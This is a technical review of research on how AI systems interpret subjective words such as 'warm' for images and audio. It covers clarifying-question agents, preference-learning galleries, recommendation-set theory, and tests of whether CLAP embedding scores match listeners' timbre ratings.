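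Importance here approximates the satisfaction at stake in the full formula. The approximation can fail because an item scores highly whenever the agent rates it as important and is unsure about it, even if the user doesn't know how to answer. Hahn and colleagues also assume that everyone gives an item the same importance, though they acknowledge that people differ. This is a serious simplification for taste words, because one person may care mostly about the shadows in a moody photo and another about the color of the sky.

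They compared this agent with two others. The second gave a language model the graph and the conversation and let it write the question. The third chose questions without the graph, giving the model only the conversation and some principles, such as asking questions that are easy to answer and not redundant. Another program simulated the user for 15 turns, answering from a detailed description of a target image.

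The third agent did best on almost every measure. On a set of 30 artistic and design images, the final picture's match to the full description scored 0.35 without questions, 0.69 with the importance-and-entropy rule, 0.86 when the language model had the graph, and 0.96 when it had only the principles. Hahn and colleagues found that the second agent relied too much on the importance scores, which were sometimes poor. The first could ask whether to include a cake when the user had already mentioned one. The probabilities and importance scores clearly explain what makes a question good, but in this test they were not the best way to produce one. The 2024 systems used Gemini 1.5, so newer models might estimate the scores better.

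Human raters also ranked the four images for each request by how closely they matched the target. An image from one of the questioning agents came first in more than 80 percent of cases overall, but random ranking would have given 75 percent because three of the four images came from those agents. On one of the three image sets, the version made without questions came first for content 21.5 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. In a separate survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 91 percent thought clarifying questions could help or were likely to help, but they were judging only the idea of the feature.

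### Training an assistant on what it recovers

Hand-written rules require someone to decide in advance what a good question looks like. M R and colleagues instead trained an assistant to learn this through practice. They hid parts of complete descriptions from the assistant but kept those parts available to the training program.

People wrote the descriptions, which were detailed accounts of photographs. A language model split each one into single details, and M R and colleagues kept the 479 descriptions that had at least 20. They hid between 1 and 15 details from each description, and a language model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, but leaves out that the sign shows a black horse and buggy, that they face right, and that the sky behind is blue.

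The assistant then questions a simulated user, a language model that has the full description but has instructions to answer only what the assistant asks. Finally, the assistant writes a description for the image generator, and a judge model checks it for each hidden detail. The reward is simple:

reward = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

For each request, the training program ran 32 conversations and reinforced the assistant's behavior in those that recovered more details than average. If the assistant can guess a blue sky without asking, most of the 32 descriptions will include it, so the guess does little to lift a conversation above the average. A question that reveals the horse and buggy does more. The training therefore favors questions with high value as the formula defines it, with the share of recovered details used in place of satisfaction.

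M R and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the assistant and tested it on 78 descriptions it had not seen in training. It was allowed one question per hidden detail, and a simulated user always answered. The untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2 percent. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 percent and the trained one 13.6 percent, so training improved the model's questions but not its guesses. A larger model would probably guess more than 15 percent of the details, but it would be very unlikely to infer a horse and buggy from the words "caution sign".

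The assistant had more trouble judging when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, up to two per hidden detail, it tended to stop too soon, and average recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across the trained versions and types of user. M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might quit at any time, expecting that it might learn to ask its best questions first. With such users, it did no better than the version trained on patient ones, recovering 65.9 percent compared with the other version's 69.1 percent.

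They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people, who each completed three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, for 456 rounds in total. In each round, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they wished. The image generator ran once, at the end of the round.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
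|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in image similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained assistant, people answered about two fewer questions and finished a minute and a half sooner, although they read and wrote more. It asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more open ones, such as what the background should include, which drew longer answers. The last row shows how much closer the final image was to the target than an image made from the participant's first request. The trained assistant's gain was almost twice as large. The difference was statistically clear but tiny on a cosine scale, and M R and colleagues acknowledge that higher similarity does not show that users are more satisfied.

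Both assistants asked questions, and participants saw no image until the questions were over. The main comparison is therefore between good questions and poorer ones. It doesn't test whether either assistant would do better than an agent that produced an image at once and let the participant correct it.

### From a horse and buggy to a warm vocal

The participants had a fixed picture to copy, always in view, and were instructed to answer from what they saw. A singer who wants a warmer vocal has no finished version to consult. In the earlier calculation, questions are most useful when the answers are nearly always right, as the participants' were.

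The hidden details were also mostly facts that anyone could put into words, such as which way a horse faces or whether there is a tree. The closest thing to a taste word in the caution-sign example is "weathered", and even that is visible on the sign. An answer about the character of a picture could introduce a new taste word, as when one participant described "warm lights, orange/yellow". The color names made "warm" clear, but few singers have equally plain words for a frequency band.

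M R and colleagues measured success by embedding similarity, the same kind of proxy that an agent asks questions to avoid relying on. The problem is less serious here than in a search for the warmest vocal, because they compared the images with the picture the participant wanted, not with a word. A study of taste words would have no such picture, so it would have to ask people whether they liked what they got.

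The results probably carry over best to questions about the circumstances of a request. M R and colleagues give the example of a picture of a family at breakfast, in which the table matters more than the food if the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalog. Similarly, a singer may be unable to define "warm" but can easily say whether the song is a lullaby or a dance track, whether every word must stay clear, and which record they have in mind. Each answer rules out some versions of warmth. Users could answer such questions without knowing anything about equalizers, though none of these studies tried this with sound.

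The closest test of asking about subjective words comes from research on writing. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) studied descriptions of school essays, from explicit ones, such as having an introduction, a body and a conclusion, to vague ones, such as being well argued. They call a description "softer" the more valid interpretations it allows. In data from 62 people, descriptions rated softer also tended to draw more distinct interpretations, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

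The same people read scripted conversations and rated the softness of the description after each turn. When each turn made the meaning more specific, the rating fell by an average of 1.94 points on a five-point scale. But it rose by 0.73 points when a turn introduced a new aspect and by 0.52 when the speaker contradicted something said earlier. So talking about a taste word can make the request clearer or less clear. Participants rated other people's imaginary requests, so the ratings show how well readers thought they understood a description, not whether anyone got a better result.

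Holter and colleagues use the softness of a description to decide when the system should ask. A language model writes ten interpretations of the description, and a program scores how much they differ, from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, the system asks before building anything. Between 30 and 65, it builds a first version, lets the user review it, and then asks. At 30 or below, it builds a version and invites suggestions. An audio agent could turn ten interpretations of "warmer" into equalizer settings and ask only if the resulting vocals sounded clearly different. This method fails if the model's interpretations are too narrow. If all ten are low-frequency boosts, the agent will treat "warm" as clear and miss the listener who wanted a cut.

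### Questions that help the user decide

The discussion so far has treated a question as a way to find out what the user already knows. Holter and colleagues doubt that users have a fixed meaning in mind when they give a soft description, and people who commission creative work often decide what they want along the way. In that case, a question may be useful because it makes the user think about what they want.

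*ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this situation. The user supplies a short brief and some reference images for a graphic design, and a language model builds a graph of decisions about the design's purpose, overall concept, content and style. Links between the decisions give reasons, such as that bright colors support a playful mood. The system asks about topics the user has not yet addressed and encourages the user to connect one level of decisions with another, for instance by considering how a mood should appear in the visuals. It asks these questions to clarify the design intent "to both the user and the system".

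A first study, which involved no questions, shows how much a brief can leave out. Participants wrote briefs for 280 design ideas, chose reference images, and then listed the features they wanted before seeing any result. The written brief stated 49 percent of these features and implied another 35 percent. The remaining 16 percent contradicted the brief, had nothing to do with it, or followed from it only weakly. Participants also rated the designs, giving an average of 3.98 out of 5 to those made with the graph and 4.02 to those made directly from the brief and images. Hegemann and colleagues found these averages statistically equivalent. As the argument for asking would predict, organizing the available information better did not produce a better match.

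In the second study, 31 people worked on their own designs for up to 15 minutes, using either ToMigo or an ordinary chat system that could generate images. ToMigo's users agreed more strongly that the system helped them work out how to generate the best possible design (3.88 versus 3.07). No other difference in the questionnaire was statistically significant, including those on developing an intention. The interviews were more favorable. One participant said that after the questions "my intentions got crisper and clearer and narrower", and another said the questions brought up features they hadn't thought about. ToMigo's users could also inspect and edit every decision in the graph, so the benefits can't be attributed to the questions alone.

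One user of the ordinary chat system had a similar experience without being asked any such questions. After seeing the first image, this person dropped part of the original idea and decided to aim for a relaxing atmosphere. Seeing a concrete result can therefore also help people decide what they want, as supporters of a quick first attempt would expect.

An agent can also combine the two approaches. The system that Wen and colleagues built chooses its questions by importance and entropy, much like Hahn and colleagues' first agent, but it illustrates each possible answer with a picture. The pictures differ mainly in the feature being asked about, and the user clicks on the closest one or types something else. In a study with 128 people working on their own ideas, those who used the system rated the match between the image and their intention 19.8 percent higher than those who wrote and revised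 requests by hand, and they reported no greater workload. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of the pictures. For the vocal, an agent could play two short clips, one with more body and one with less harshness, and ask which is closer to "warm", so the singer wouldn't have to describe the sound.

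## Showing alternatives: how it works and the case for it

A singer can say which of two clips is closer to "warm" just by recognizing the better one. Supporters of showing alternatives want the whole exchange to work this way, with the agent using each choice to prepare a better set of clips.

Comparison may also make people's feedback more candid. In *Getting the right design and the design right* (Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues, 2006), users tested either one interface design or three that did the same job in different styles. Users who saw a design alone rated it significantly higher and criticized it less than users who saw it with the other two. So if an agent returns one vocal and asks whether it is right, a singer may say yes even if they would have preferred another version. However, the study only covered interfaces, and more candid criticism doesn't guarantee a better final result.

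### How an agent learns from a choice

The usual method is preferential Bayesian optimization. It models a person's hidden preferences from their choices and uses the model to pick the next candidates. The search works much like FxSearcher's, but the user's choices replace the similarity score.

Let x be a complete group of settings and U(x) the user's satisfaction with the result. Nobody can write U down in advance, including the user. The program therefore starts with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates U on the assumption that similar settings please the user about equally. It also needs a rule that links satisfaction to choices. A common one is:

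P(user picks xᵢ) = exp(U(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(U(xⱼ))

The sum runs over all the candidates in the set. If three vocals have satisfaction values of 2, 1 and 0, the user picks them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. Under this rule, the user sometimes picks a worse candidate, and does so more often when the candidates are almost equally good.

After each choice, the program gives more weight to the preferences that would have made that choice likely. The singer in the earlier example has a 60 percent chance of wanting more body and a 40 percent chance of wanting less harshness. If the right edit is worth 2 and the wrong one 0 on this scale, a singer who wants less harshness would pick the less harsh clip 88 percent of the time, and one who wants more body would pick it by mistake 12 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, picking that clip raises the chance that the singer wants less harshness from 40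 to 83 percent. The Gaussian process makes the same kind of update across all settings, so a choice also raises the predicted satisfaction with similar settings.

The program then has to pick new candidates. Many systems use expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(0, U(x) − U(x⁺))]

Here x⁺ is the best setting so far. Suppose one candidate is certain to be better than x⁺ by 0.1, and another is equally likely to be better or worse by 1. The safe candidate has an expected improvement of 0.1 and the risky one 0.5, because the user can keep the old clip if the new one is worse. A near-copy of the current best has an expected improvement of almost zero.

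### A gallery of photos

The best-known interface of this kind is in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020). It adjusts 12 color parameters of a photo, but the user sees only a grid of 25 versions. All 25 lie on a plane through the space of settings, so the pictures change gradually across the grid.

The best photo so far sits at the center of the slice. The program puts the setting with the highest expected improvement at one corner, which fixes one direction of the slice. It then chooses the other direction, at right angles to the first, to maximize the average expected improvement across the slice. When the user clicks a picture, the grid zooms in around it to a quarter of the previous area. The round ends after four clicks. The program then records that the chosen setting beat the center and the four corners, updates its model and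 chooses a new slice.

Koyama and colleagues first tested the search on simulated users, whose preferences were mathematical functions of 5 to 20 parameters. The search came much closer to the best setting than an older method that gave the user one slider per round. Choosing the slices by expected improvement also beat choosing them at random, but only after the first few rounds, or after ten rounds with 20 parameters. Before then, the program had seen so few choices that it had little to guide its search.

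Six people then edited two photos each to make them appealing to friends on social media. They were satisfied after 5.36 rounds on average, not counting one task in which a participant already liked the original. A round took 14.8 seconds, so a satisfactory photo took about 80 seconds. Five of the six were novices. This is good evidence that people can adjust 12 parameters without understanding any of them. But nobody used a competing interface, and "appealing" is a less specific goal than "moody".

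A demonstration with human body shapes is closer to the problem of acting on a taste word. The ten parameters came from a statistical model and had no obvious meaning, so a user could hardly have set them by hand. The user started from a description of a stout, thick-necked man in the novel *The Maltese Falcon* and reached a matching body in seven rounds.

One participant in the photo study reported choosing pictures "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". Supporters of showing alternatives can count this as a success, but it conflicts with the model's assumption that U never changes. The model gave choices the participant made before discovering those criteria the same weight as later ones. Koyama and colleagues suggest letting users discard old choices.

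They also warn that the method may not work for sound, because the grid relies on people recognizing each option at a glance. The method cannot handle on/off choices, such as whether to use an effect at all, and Bayesian optimization tends to perform poorly with more than about 20 parameters. Text2FX's equalizer and reverb together have 41, so an audio agent would first have to decide which few parameters matter for "warm", and it would have to play a handful of clips per round instead of 25.

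### Starting from other people's choices

Sequential Gallery starts each session with no information about the user's preferences, even though some preferences are widely shared. Few people who ask for a "warm" photo, for example, want it bluer. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2025) describes Meta-PO, which keeps a separate preference model from each earlier session and uses them all to choose the new user's first grid. After each choice, Meta-PO gives more weight to the earlier models whose rankings agree with those of the new user's own model. The earlier models gradually lose influence, so the last rounds depend only on the new user's choices.

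Keeping the models separate is useful for a word like "warm". One of Sabin and colleagues' two listeners had an equalizer curve that boosted low frequencies, while the other's cut them. Averaging the curves would partly cancel these changes and might suit neither listener. With separate models, a few of the new singer's choices can show which listener the singer resembles.

Li and colleagues tested this with 36 people in three groups of 12. Each person edited 16 photos to fit a word, interpreting it as they liked, with up to 15 rounds per photo. Two groups used "warm", "cold", "golden hour" and "blue hour". The third group used "winter", "summer", "pastel" and "vintage", but its program drew on sessions with the other four words.

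| | No earlier data | Data on the same words | Data on other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos that satisfied the participant | 77% | 97% | 96% |
| Average rounds to a satisfactory photo | 9.54 | 5.86 | 7.41 |

These figures record whether people were satisfied with their own reading of a taste word, which most of the evidence on acting from a score does not. Earlier users' choices clearly helped. The averages leave out photos that never satisfied anyone, which makes the group without earlier data look better than it was. The result for other words is less certain because those words may have been easier. All three groups used a gallery, so the study can't show whether a gallery is better than asking a question or showing a single result.

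When the program had no earlier data, participants still had no satisfactory photo after 15 rounds almost a quarter of the time. Choosing is easy, but a program that learns only from choices can take a long time to find what someone wants. Earlier data can also mislead the program. Li and colleagues note that models built mostly from warm styles may slow down a user who wants a cold one. They also note that a person may start out wanting "subtle warmth" and end up preferring a dramatic vintage look.

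Sometimes a result also has to meet a requirement that the user cannot judge by looking. Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design*, studied online advertisements, which should please the designer but also get enough clicks. A separate model predicts the click rate, and the program looks for the pair of designs with the highest value of:

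E[max(U(xᵢ), U(xⱼ))] × P(both designs meet the minimum click rate)

The left-hand factor is the designer's expected satisfaction with the better of the two designs. Eleven professional designers used the system, making 50 choices for each advertisement and averaging 4.2 seconds per choice. One complained that a version without the click requirement often produced "ridiculously bad ones", which made choosing trivial. With the requirement, the same designer was "quite indecisive" because both options were often good. The two versions aren't directly comparable, because designers using the one without the requirement also had to think about clicks themselves.

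An audio agent could use a similarity score in the same way. Every clip would need a minimum score for "warm", and the singer would choose among those that passed. The score would only have to exclude clearly wrong results, which is much easier than finding the best one. It could still exclude clips with a kind of warmth that the network fails to recognize.

### Naming what differs

In all these systems, the user sees that the candidates differ but may not know how. *Axes-and-Tags* (Gupta, Sarukkai and Fatahalian) uses a language model to name the differences. For the request "a car", the model lists axes such as car type, background and color. It then selects one axis and writes short tags for it, such as "red", "blue" and "silver". The program generates a picture for each tag. The user sees six labeled pictures, picks one, and moves on to the next axis with that tag fixed.

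The program writes the tags before it makes the pictures. It also gives temporary tags to the axes the user hasn't reached, so the background doesn't change while the user is choosing a color. For the vocal, a similar agent might offer clips that differ only in low-frequency body, then clips that differ only in harshness. The labels would give the singer words for the next request, which an unlabeled grid cannot do.

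Gupta and colleagues report that user feedback suggests this structure makes it easier to start from a blank canvas. They also describe two kinds of failure. When asked for a startup name, the model suggested "brand color" as an axis, and a tag such as "dramatic lighting" was sometimes too loose to hold the lighting constant, because many kinds of light are dramatic. That tag is itself a taste word, so the system's labels can contain the same ambiguity it is meant to resolve.

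Fixing one axis at a time also assumes that the choices are fairly independent. A singer might like extra body only in a dry recording. If the agent settles the amount of body while the reverb is still long, the singer will reject the extra body and may never hear the combination they would have liked. Users can edit the tags later, but they would first have to suspect that they had missed a better combination. A preference model over all the parameters can in principle learn such combinations, but it needs more rounds.

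### When the best set is also the best question

If an agent has room for only two clips, the two that the singer is most likely to want are also, under fairly general assumptions, the two that would reveal the most about the singer's taste. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved this in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*.

Take a set S. Its value as a recommendation, R(S), is the expected satisfaction with whichever clip the singer picks. Its value as a question, Q(S), is the expected satisfaction with the best result the agent could deliver after learning which clip that was:

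R(S) = E[ max over x in S of U(x) ]

Q(S) = E_choice[ max_y E[U(y) | choice from S] ]

Q(S) is the first term of the value of information formula, with the singer's choice as the answer.

Suppose the agent plays two exaggerated clips, one with a huge low-frequency boost and one with a drastic cut to the harsh frequencies. The singer would give 5 points to the clip that goes the right way and 0 to the other. The pair is worth 5 as a recommendation but 10 as a question, because the agent learns from the singer's choice which moderate edit to deliver. But the agent could replace each exaggerated clip with the moderate edit it would deliver if the singer chose that clip. The new pair is worth 10 both as a question and as a recommendation, and the singer gets the right vocal one round sooner.

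The proof in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) generalizes this replacement. Call the new set T(S). Its value as a recommendation is at least the old set's value as a question, since the singer can always take what the agent would have delivered. Any set is also worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation, since the agent can simply deliver the clip the singer picked. If S* is the best recommendation set of a given size, then for every other set S of that size:

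Q(S) ≤ R(T(S)) ≤ R(S*) ≤ Q(S*)

So no set of that size makes a better question than S*. The agent can try to please the singer in every round without giving up information, and the singer can stop whenever a clip is good enough.

The result also saves computing time. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that an exact search for the best question among 506 options took two weeks. Repeating the replacement step until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, but it can settle on a set that is not the best.

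The theorem assumes that the singer always picks their favorite clip. It also holds, for sets of up to a given size, if the singer errs at a fixed rate. Under the choice rule that Sequential Gallery uses, in which close calls produce more errors, the best recommendation set is only close to the best question. The loss is usually small because a mistake between two good clips hardly matters and a mistake between a good and a bad one is rare. With satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, Viappiani and Boutilier work out three cases for a rather unreliable chooser:

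| Satisfaction with the two options | Chance of picking the worse one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 5% | 0.047 |
| 1 and 0.99 | 49% | 0.005 |
| 0.66 and 0.33 | 27% | 0.089 |

For this chooser, the loss with two options can never exceed 0.093.

Other assumptions are harder to meet with taste words. The agent must start with sensible probabilities for what the singer might want, and it will miss any kind of warmth it has not considered, as with Holter and colleagues' ten interpretations. The singer's preferences must also stay fixed, though Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often form their preferences while deciding. Finally, the theorem covers only the next choice. Boutilier's earlier point that some questions are useful only together applies here too, so an agent that expects several rounds might do better with a set that looks worse now.

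The theorem compares sets of clips only with other sets of the same size. It doesn't show that choosing between clips is better than answering a question in words, and it doesn't account for the time and effort of listening. If the singer can say that the song is a lullaby, that answer may rule out more versions of "warm" than any pair of clips could.

### How far apart the candidates should be

Two nearly identical clips teach the agent nothing. Every kind of singer would pick either one about half the time, so the choice leaves the 60 and 40 percent estimates where they were. An agent can easily make this mistake by showing the results with the highest individual estimates, as this example shows:

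| Edit | Singer wants body (60%) | Singer wants less harshness (40%) | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate low boost | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Strong low boost | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Cut to harsh frequencies | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |

Showing the two boosts, which have the highest estimates, is worth 6.8, no more than showing the moderate boost alone. Both kinds of singer prefer the moderate boost to the strong one, so a singer's choice doesn't show which kind they are. Pairing the moderate boost with the cut raises the value to 10, even though the cut has the lowest estimate of the three.

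Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that a set should contain options that suit different likely tastes, not just options with different attributes. Two equalizer settings can differ in a dozen parameters and sound alike, or sound very different and please nobody. The image-difference measure of Marks and colleagues removes near-duplicates, but it does not measure whether anyone would want the pictures that remain. For "warm", an agent could treat the crowdsourced equalizer curves as a sample of likely tastes. It would start with the clip that has the highest expected satisfaction, then keep adding the clip that most raises expected satisfaction with the user's favorite in the set. If users choose without error, adding a clip later helps no more than adding it earlier would have, so this procedure is guaranteed to come reasonably close to the best possible set.

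The right spread of alternatives also changes as the agent learns. Sequential Gallery starts each round with a wide view and narrows it with every click. Meta-PO chooses the last corner of its slice by assuming that the user will prefer the corner it has just picked, then calculating which further candidate would be most useful. In simulations, the gap to the best result was 30 percent smaller with this method than with searching at right angles.

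*From Metrics to Meaning* (2024) offers evidence from a much larger group that the contents of a gallery matter. In a field study, 808 people designed a simple two-dimensional car. Some galleries came from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best design it finds of each of many kinds. These galleries increased engagement and led to better designs compared with a random control. Random designs also vary, so variety alone was evidently not enough to produce these improvements.

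### What a second candidate is worth

The Text2FX listening test allows a rough estimate of what users gain from having a choice. In the equalizer evaluations, listeners gave a positive rating to the cosine version 48.26 percent of the time, to the directional version 45.49 percent, and to both 26.74 percent. Adding the two rates counts the shared successes twice, so the share with at least one success is:

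48.26 + 45.49 − 26.74 = 67.01 percent

A user who could pick from the pair would therefore have had a vocal that moved in the right direction at most 67 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the better method alone. The 67 percent figure assumes that the user always picks a successful version when there is one. In the other third of cases, neither version succeeded, and the user would have needed another round.

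Chu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between the ratings of the two methods and concluded that each has its own strengths. However, the methods do not complement each other especially well when results are counted only as successes or failures. Two unrelated methods with the same success rates would have produced at least one success 72 percent of the time.

Random settings succeeded in 22.22 percent of the equalizer evaluations. If two random attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 1 − 0.7778² = 39.5 percent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests are hard for any setting. One CLAP search is therefore more likely to succeed than two random settings, and matching two searches would take five random settings. But the second random setting adds 17 percentage points, almost as much as the 19 that the second search adds, so much of the benefit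 of a second search comes from having another try.

For reverb, showing two searched versions works about as well as showing two random settings. At least one of the searched versions succeeded 74.2 percent of the time, and the same calculation gives 74.0 percent for the random settings. An agent asked for a more "spacious" vocal could therefore skip two long searches and offer two random reverbs in a moment.

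## Do the scores match what people hear and see?

An agent can offer two random reverbs without a score, but to return a single equalizer setting for "warm", it has to rely on higher-scoring settings sounding warmer to people. In the Text2FX listening test, people approved of about half the edits that a CLAP search produced, but the bad edits could have come from the score, the search or the effects. To test a score alone, researchers collect people's ratings of a fixed set of sounds or images and check whether the scores match the ratings.

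### Sixty-one instruments and sixteen words

*Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?* (Deng, Pardo and Pappas, 2026) is the most direct test with taste words. Timbre is the character of a sound apart from its pitch and loudness, and words like "warm" and "raspy" describe it. The researchers tested four networks that embed text and audio in one space. Two versions of CLAP, MS-CLAP and LAION-CLAP, learned from recordings of all kinds, including speech and everyday noises. MuQ-MuLan learned from music paired with titles, tags and descriptions. OpenFLAM can match words to particular moments in a recording, but the researchers used its embedding of the whole clip because their clips were short and fairly uniform.

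The first experiment used an existing set of ratings. Thirty-four musically trained listeners had heard short clips of 61 instruments, 37 Chinese and 24 Western, and rated on a nine-point scale how well each of 16 words fitted. The average ratings form a table with 61 rows and 16 columns, and each network filled in a table of the same shape with its similarity scores. For every word, Deng and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the two columns:

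r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(eᵢ − ē)²)

Here hᵢ is the listeners' average rating of instrument i, eᵢ is the network's score for it, and h̄ and ē are the averages over all instruments. A correlation of 1 means that a plot of scores against ratings is a rising straight line, −1 means that it is a falling straight line, and 0 means that scores and ratings have no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so it isn't lowered when a network's scores span a narrower range than the listeners' ratings.

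| Network | Mean correlation over 16 words | Words with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 0.117 | 12 |
| MS-CLAP | 0.027 | 7 |
| OpenFLAM | 0.021 | 7 |
| MuQ-MuLan | −0.011 | 7 |

Random scores would have an average correlation of about zero with the ratings, with positive correlations for about eight words, so three of the four networks did no better than chance. LAION-CLAP did better, but a correlation of 0.117 means its score accounts for little more than 1 percent of the variation in the ratings.

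Deng and colleagues also compared the tables row by row, which tests whether a network can match words to a given instrument. LAION-CLAP had the highest average correlation for the Chinese instruments, 0.162, but only 0.027 for the Western ones. OpenFLAM did best on the Western instruments, with positive correlations for 18 of 24. No network's scores consistently matched listeners' ratings closely. A program that searches a library for "a warm instrument" depends on this kind of ranking, and on these results it would do little better than picking at random.

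### Turning one effect up

The second experiment is closer to what an agent does to a vocal. Deng and colleagues took the 20 most common equalizer words and the 20 most common reverb words in the crowdsourced SocialFX data, along with the settings people had chosen for them. They applied each setting to a guitar, a piano and a classical ensemble at five strengths, which gave 120 series of recordings for every network to score. For each recording they calculated how far the effect had moved the score:

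Δ = cos(word, processed recording) − cos(word, original recording)

If the network understands the word, Δ should rise as the effect gets stronger.

| Network | Score rose with strength, equalizer | Score rose with strength, reverb | Both effects | Full effect scored higher than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuQ-MuLan | 68.3% | 88.3% | 78.3% | 64.2% |
| LAION-CLAP | 61.7% | 83.3% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
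| MS-CLAP | 73.3% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| OpenFLAM | 56.7% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 40.0% |

OpenFLAM's score again moved in the right direction about half the time, while the other three models' scores did so more than 70 percent of the time. MuQ-MuLan, which was useless for ranking instruments, did best here. Reverb was clearly easier than equalization for MuQ-MuLan and LAION-CLAP. MS-CLAP's score rose slightly less often for reverb than for equalization, but it rose more steadily and more often finished above the original. The words that worked best overall were "haunting", "deep", "church", "spacious", "distorted" and "echo", most of which people use for reverb.

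Part of this advantage may have the same cause as random reverb's high success rate in the Text2FX test. Deng and colleagues scored each word only against its own settings, so a network that simply detects reverb would do well on "church", "spacious" and "echo". The experiment can't show whether any of the networks could tell a "church" reverb from a "haunting" one.

In the table, MuQ-MuLan's score rose with effect strength in 78.3 percent of series but finished above the original recording's score in only 64.2 percent. So in at least 14 percent of series, the score rose as the effect got stronger but still ended no higher than the original's. An agent that accepted only edits that scored above the original would reject these.

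Success on one recording also did little to predict success on another. For MuQ-MuLan, the score rose on all three recordings for 47.5 percent of the words. If results on the three recordings were independent, each with a 78.3 percent chance of success, the expected figure would be 48.0 percent (0.783³). The two versions of CLAP were only slightly more consistent than independence would predict. A developer who checks that the score works for "warm" on a guitar therefore learns little about whether it will work for "warm" on a piano.

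Nobody listened to the processed recordings in this experiment. Deng and colleagues assumed that applying the crowd's "warm" setting more strongly makes any recording sound warmer. When it doesn't, a falling score may be correct, so the percentages measure agreement with the crowd's settings, not directly with what people hear.

### Why a score can follow a change but rank sounds badly

These two results are easier to reconcile if we think of the score as having two parts:

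score = b + k × w

Here w is how well listeners think the word fits the sound, and k is a small positive number. The term b covers everything else that affects the similarity score, such as the instrument, the notes it plays, and how it was recorded. Suppose k is 0.01. Listeners give a cello 8 out of 9 for warmth, and its b is 0.10, so its score is 0.18. They give a trumpet only 4, but its b is 0.20, perhaps because brass music is often captioned "warm" in the training data. The trumpet's score is therefore 0.24, which wrongly ranks it as warmer than the cello.

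Now suppose an equalizer raises the trumpet's warmth from 4 to 6. Its score goes from 0.24 to 0.26, which is the right direction, because b is the same before and after and cancels out:

Δ = k × (w₂ − w₁)

These numbers are invented, but the explanation fits the design of the experiments. The instrument clips also differed in pitch, dynamics and recording conditions, and Deng and colleagues ran the second experiment partly to keep these constant. In practice, b will also shift a little during an edit. For example, a big low-frequency boost might make a guitar resemble a bass, which could move the score in the wrong direction.

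*MuseTimbre* (2026) also supports the idea that content outweighs timbre. In one test, a network had to find the clip with the same timbre as a given clip, and at least one wrong candidate had the same notes as the given clip in a different timbre. A standard CLAP network chose correctly 53 percent of the time, which rose to 88 percent after further training on a task that depends on timbre. The clips were synthetic, so results may differ for real recordings.

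The audio half of CLAP does seem to capture timbre. Tian, Lattner and Saitis (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings*, found that features from a CLAP network were a good match for listeners' judgments of which sounds have a similar timbre. That comparison involved no words, so the weak point is apparently the link between a sound's timbre and the word for it. A singer who can supply a reference track may therefore get better results from an embedding than one who types "warm".

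The score is therefore most trustworthy when an agent compares settings of one effect on one recording. It is less trustworthy when the candidates differ in other ways, for instance if one vocal has extra low frequencies and another has distortion and a shifted pitch. Even a score that moves in the right direction doesn't show where to stop adjusting the effect, which matters a great deal when an agent searches for the highest score.

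### Ordinary descriptions

Taste words are a hard case, and researchers have collected many more ratings for plain descriptions of sounds, such as "a dog barking behind a human speech", than for taste words. In *RELATE*, Kanamori, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) asked listeners to rate how well a text matched an audio clip, from 0 (no match) to 10 (exact match). Some clips were real recordings and others came from four text-to-audio programs. To catch careless listeners, they included mismatched pairs and removed anyone who rated these too highly.

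Kanamori and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores put the audio-text pairs in the same order as the ratings and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The similarity score's correlation with the ratings was 0.181 using MS-CLAP and 0.351 using LAION-CLAP. A predictor they trained on 2,862 rated pairs reached 0.383, a small improvement overall. For clips with music, however, it reached 0.599, compared with 0.186 for LAION-CLAP. They suggest that listeners recognize music easily and rate it highly, and that the predictor learned to score it highly too. If so, little of the gain comes from better judging what the music sounds like.

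Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Human-CLAP*, used the same collection of ratings to improve the similarity score itself. Ordinary CLAP training treats every caption as a perfect match for its recording, although some captions leave things out. Takano and colleagues continued the training of LAION-CLAP on 1,925 rated pairs, with a loss that has two parts:

loss = 0.1 × (contrastive loss, weighted by rating) + average of |rating − cosine|

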